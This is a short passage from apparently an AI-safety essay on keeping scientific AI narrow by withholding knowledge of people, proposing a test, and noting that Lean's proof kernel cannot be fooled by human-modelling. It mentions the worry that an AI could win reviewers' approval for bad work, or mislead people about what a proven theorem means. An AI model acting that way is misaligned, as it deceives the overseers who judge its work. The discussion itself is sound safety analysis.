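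A narrow system might not stay narrow. The models that first trained on coloured grids later learned from text faster than models that hadn't. A capable scientific AI might likewise learn about people quickly once it had long conversations with them or access to the internet. To keep it narrow, developers would have to control what data the system receives after training as well as during it.

Researchers could test this directly by training a large model only on formal mathematics and physical measurements, then measuring how well it does new science and how well it predicts what people believe and want. Until someone does this at the scale of today's leading models, the combination remains possible but unsupported.

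Keeping knowledge of people out of an AI may also be less necessary in formal mathematics. Kumar and Garrabrant feared that an AI could win approval for bad work by learning what reviewers like, but Lean's kernel checks proofs by fixed rules. A prover can't use knowledge of people to get an invalid proof past the kernel, though it could still mislead people about what the theorem means or why it matters.
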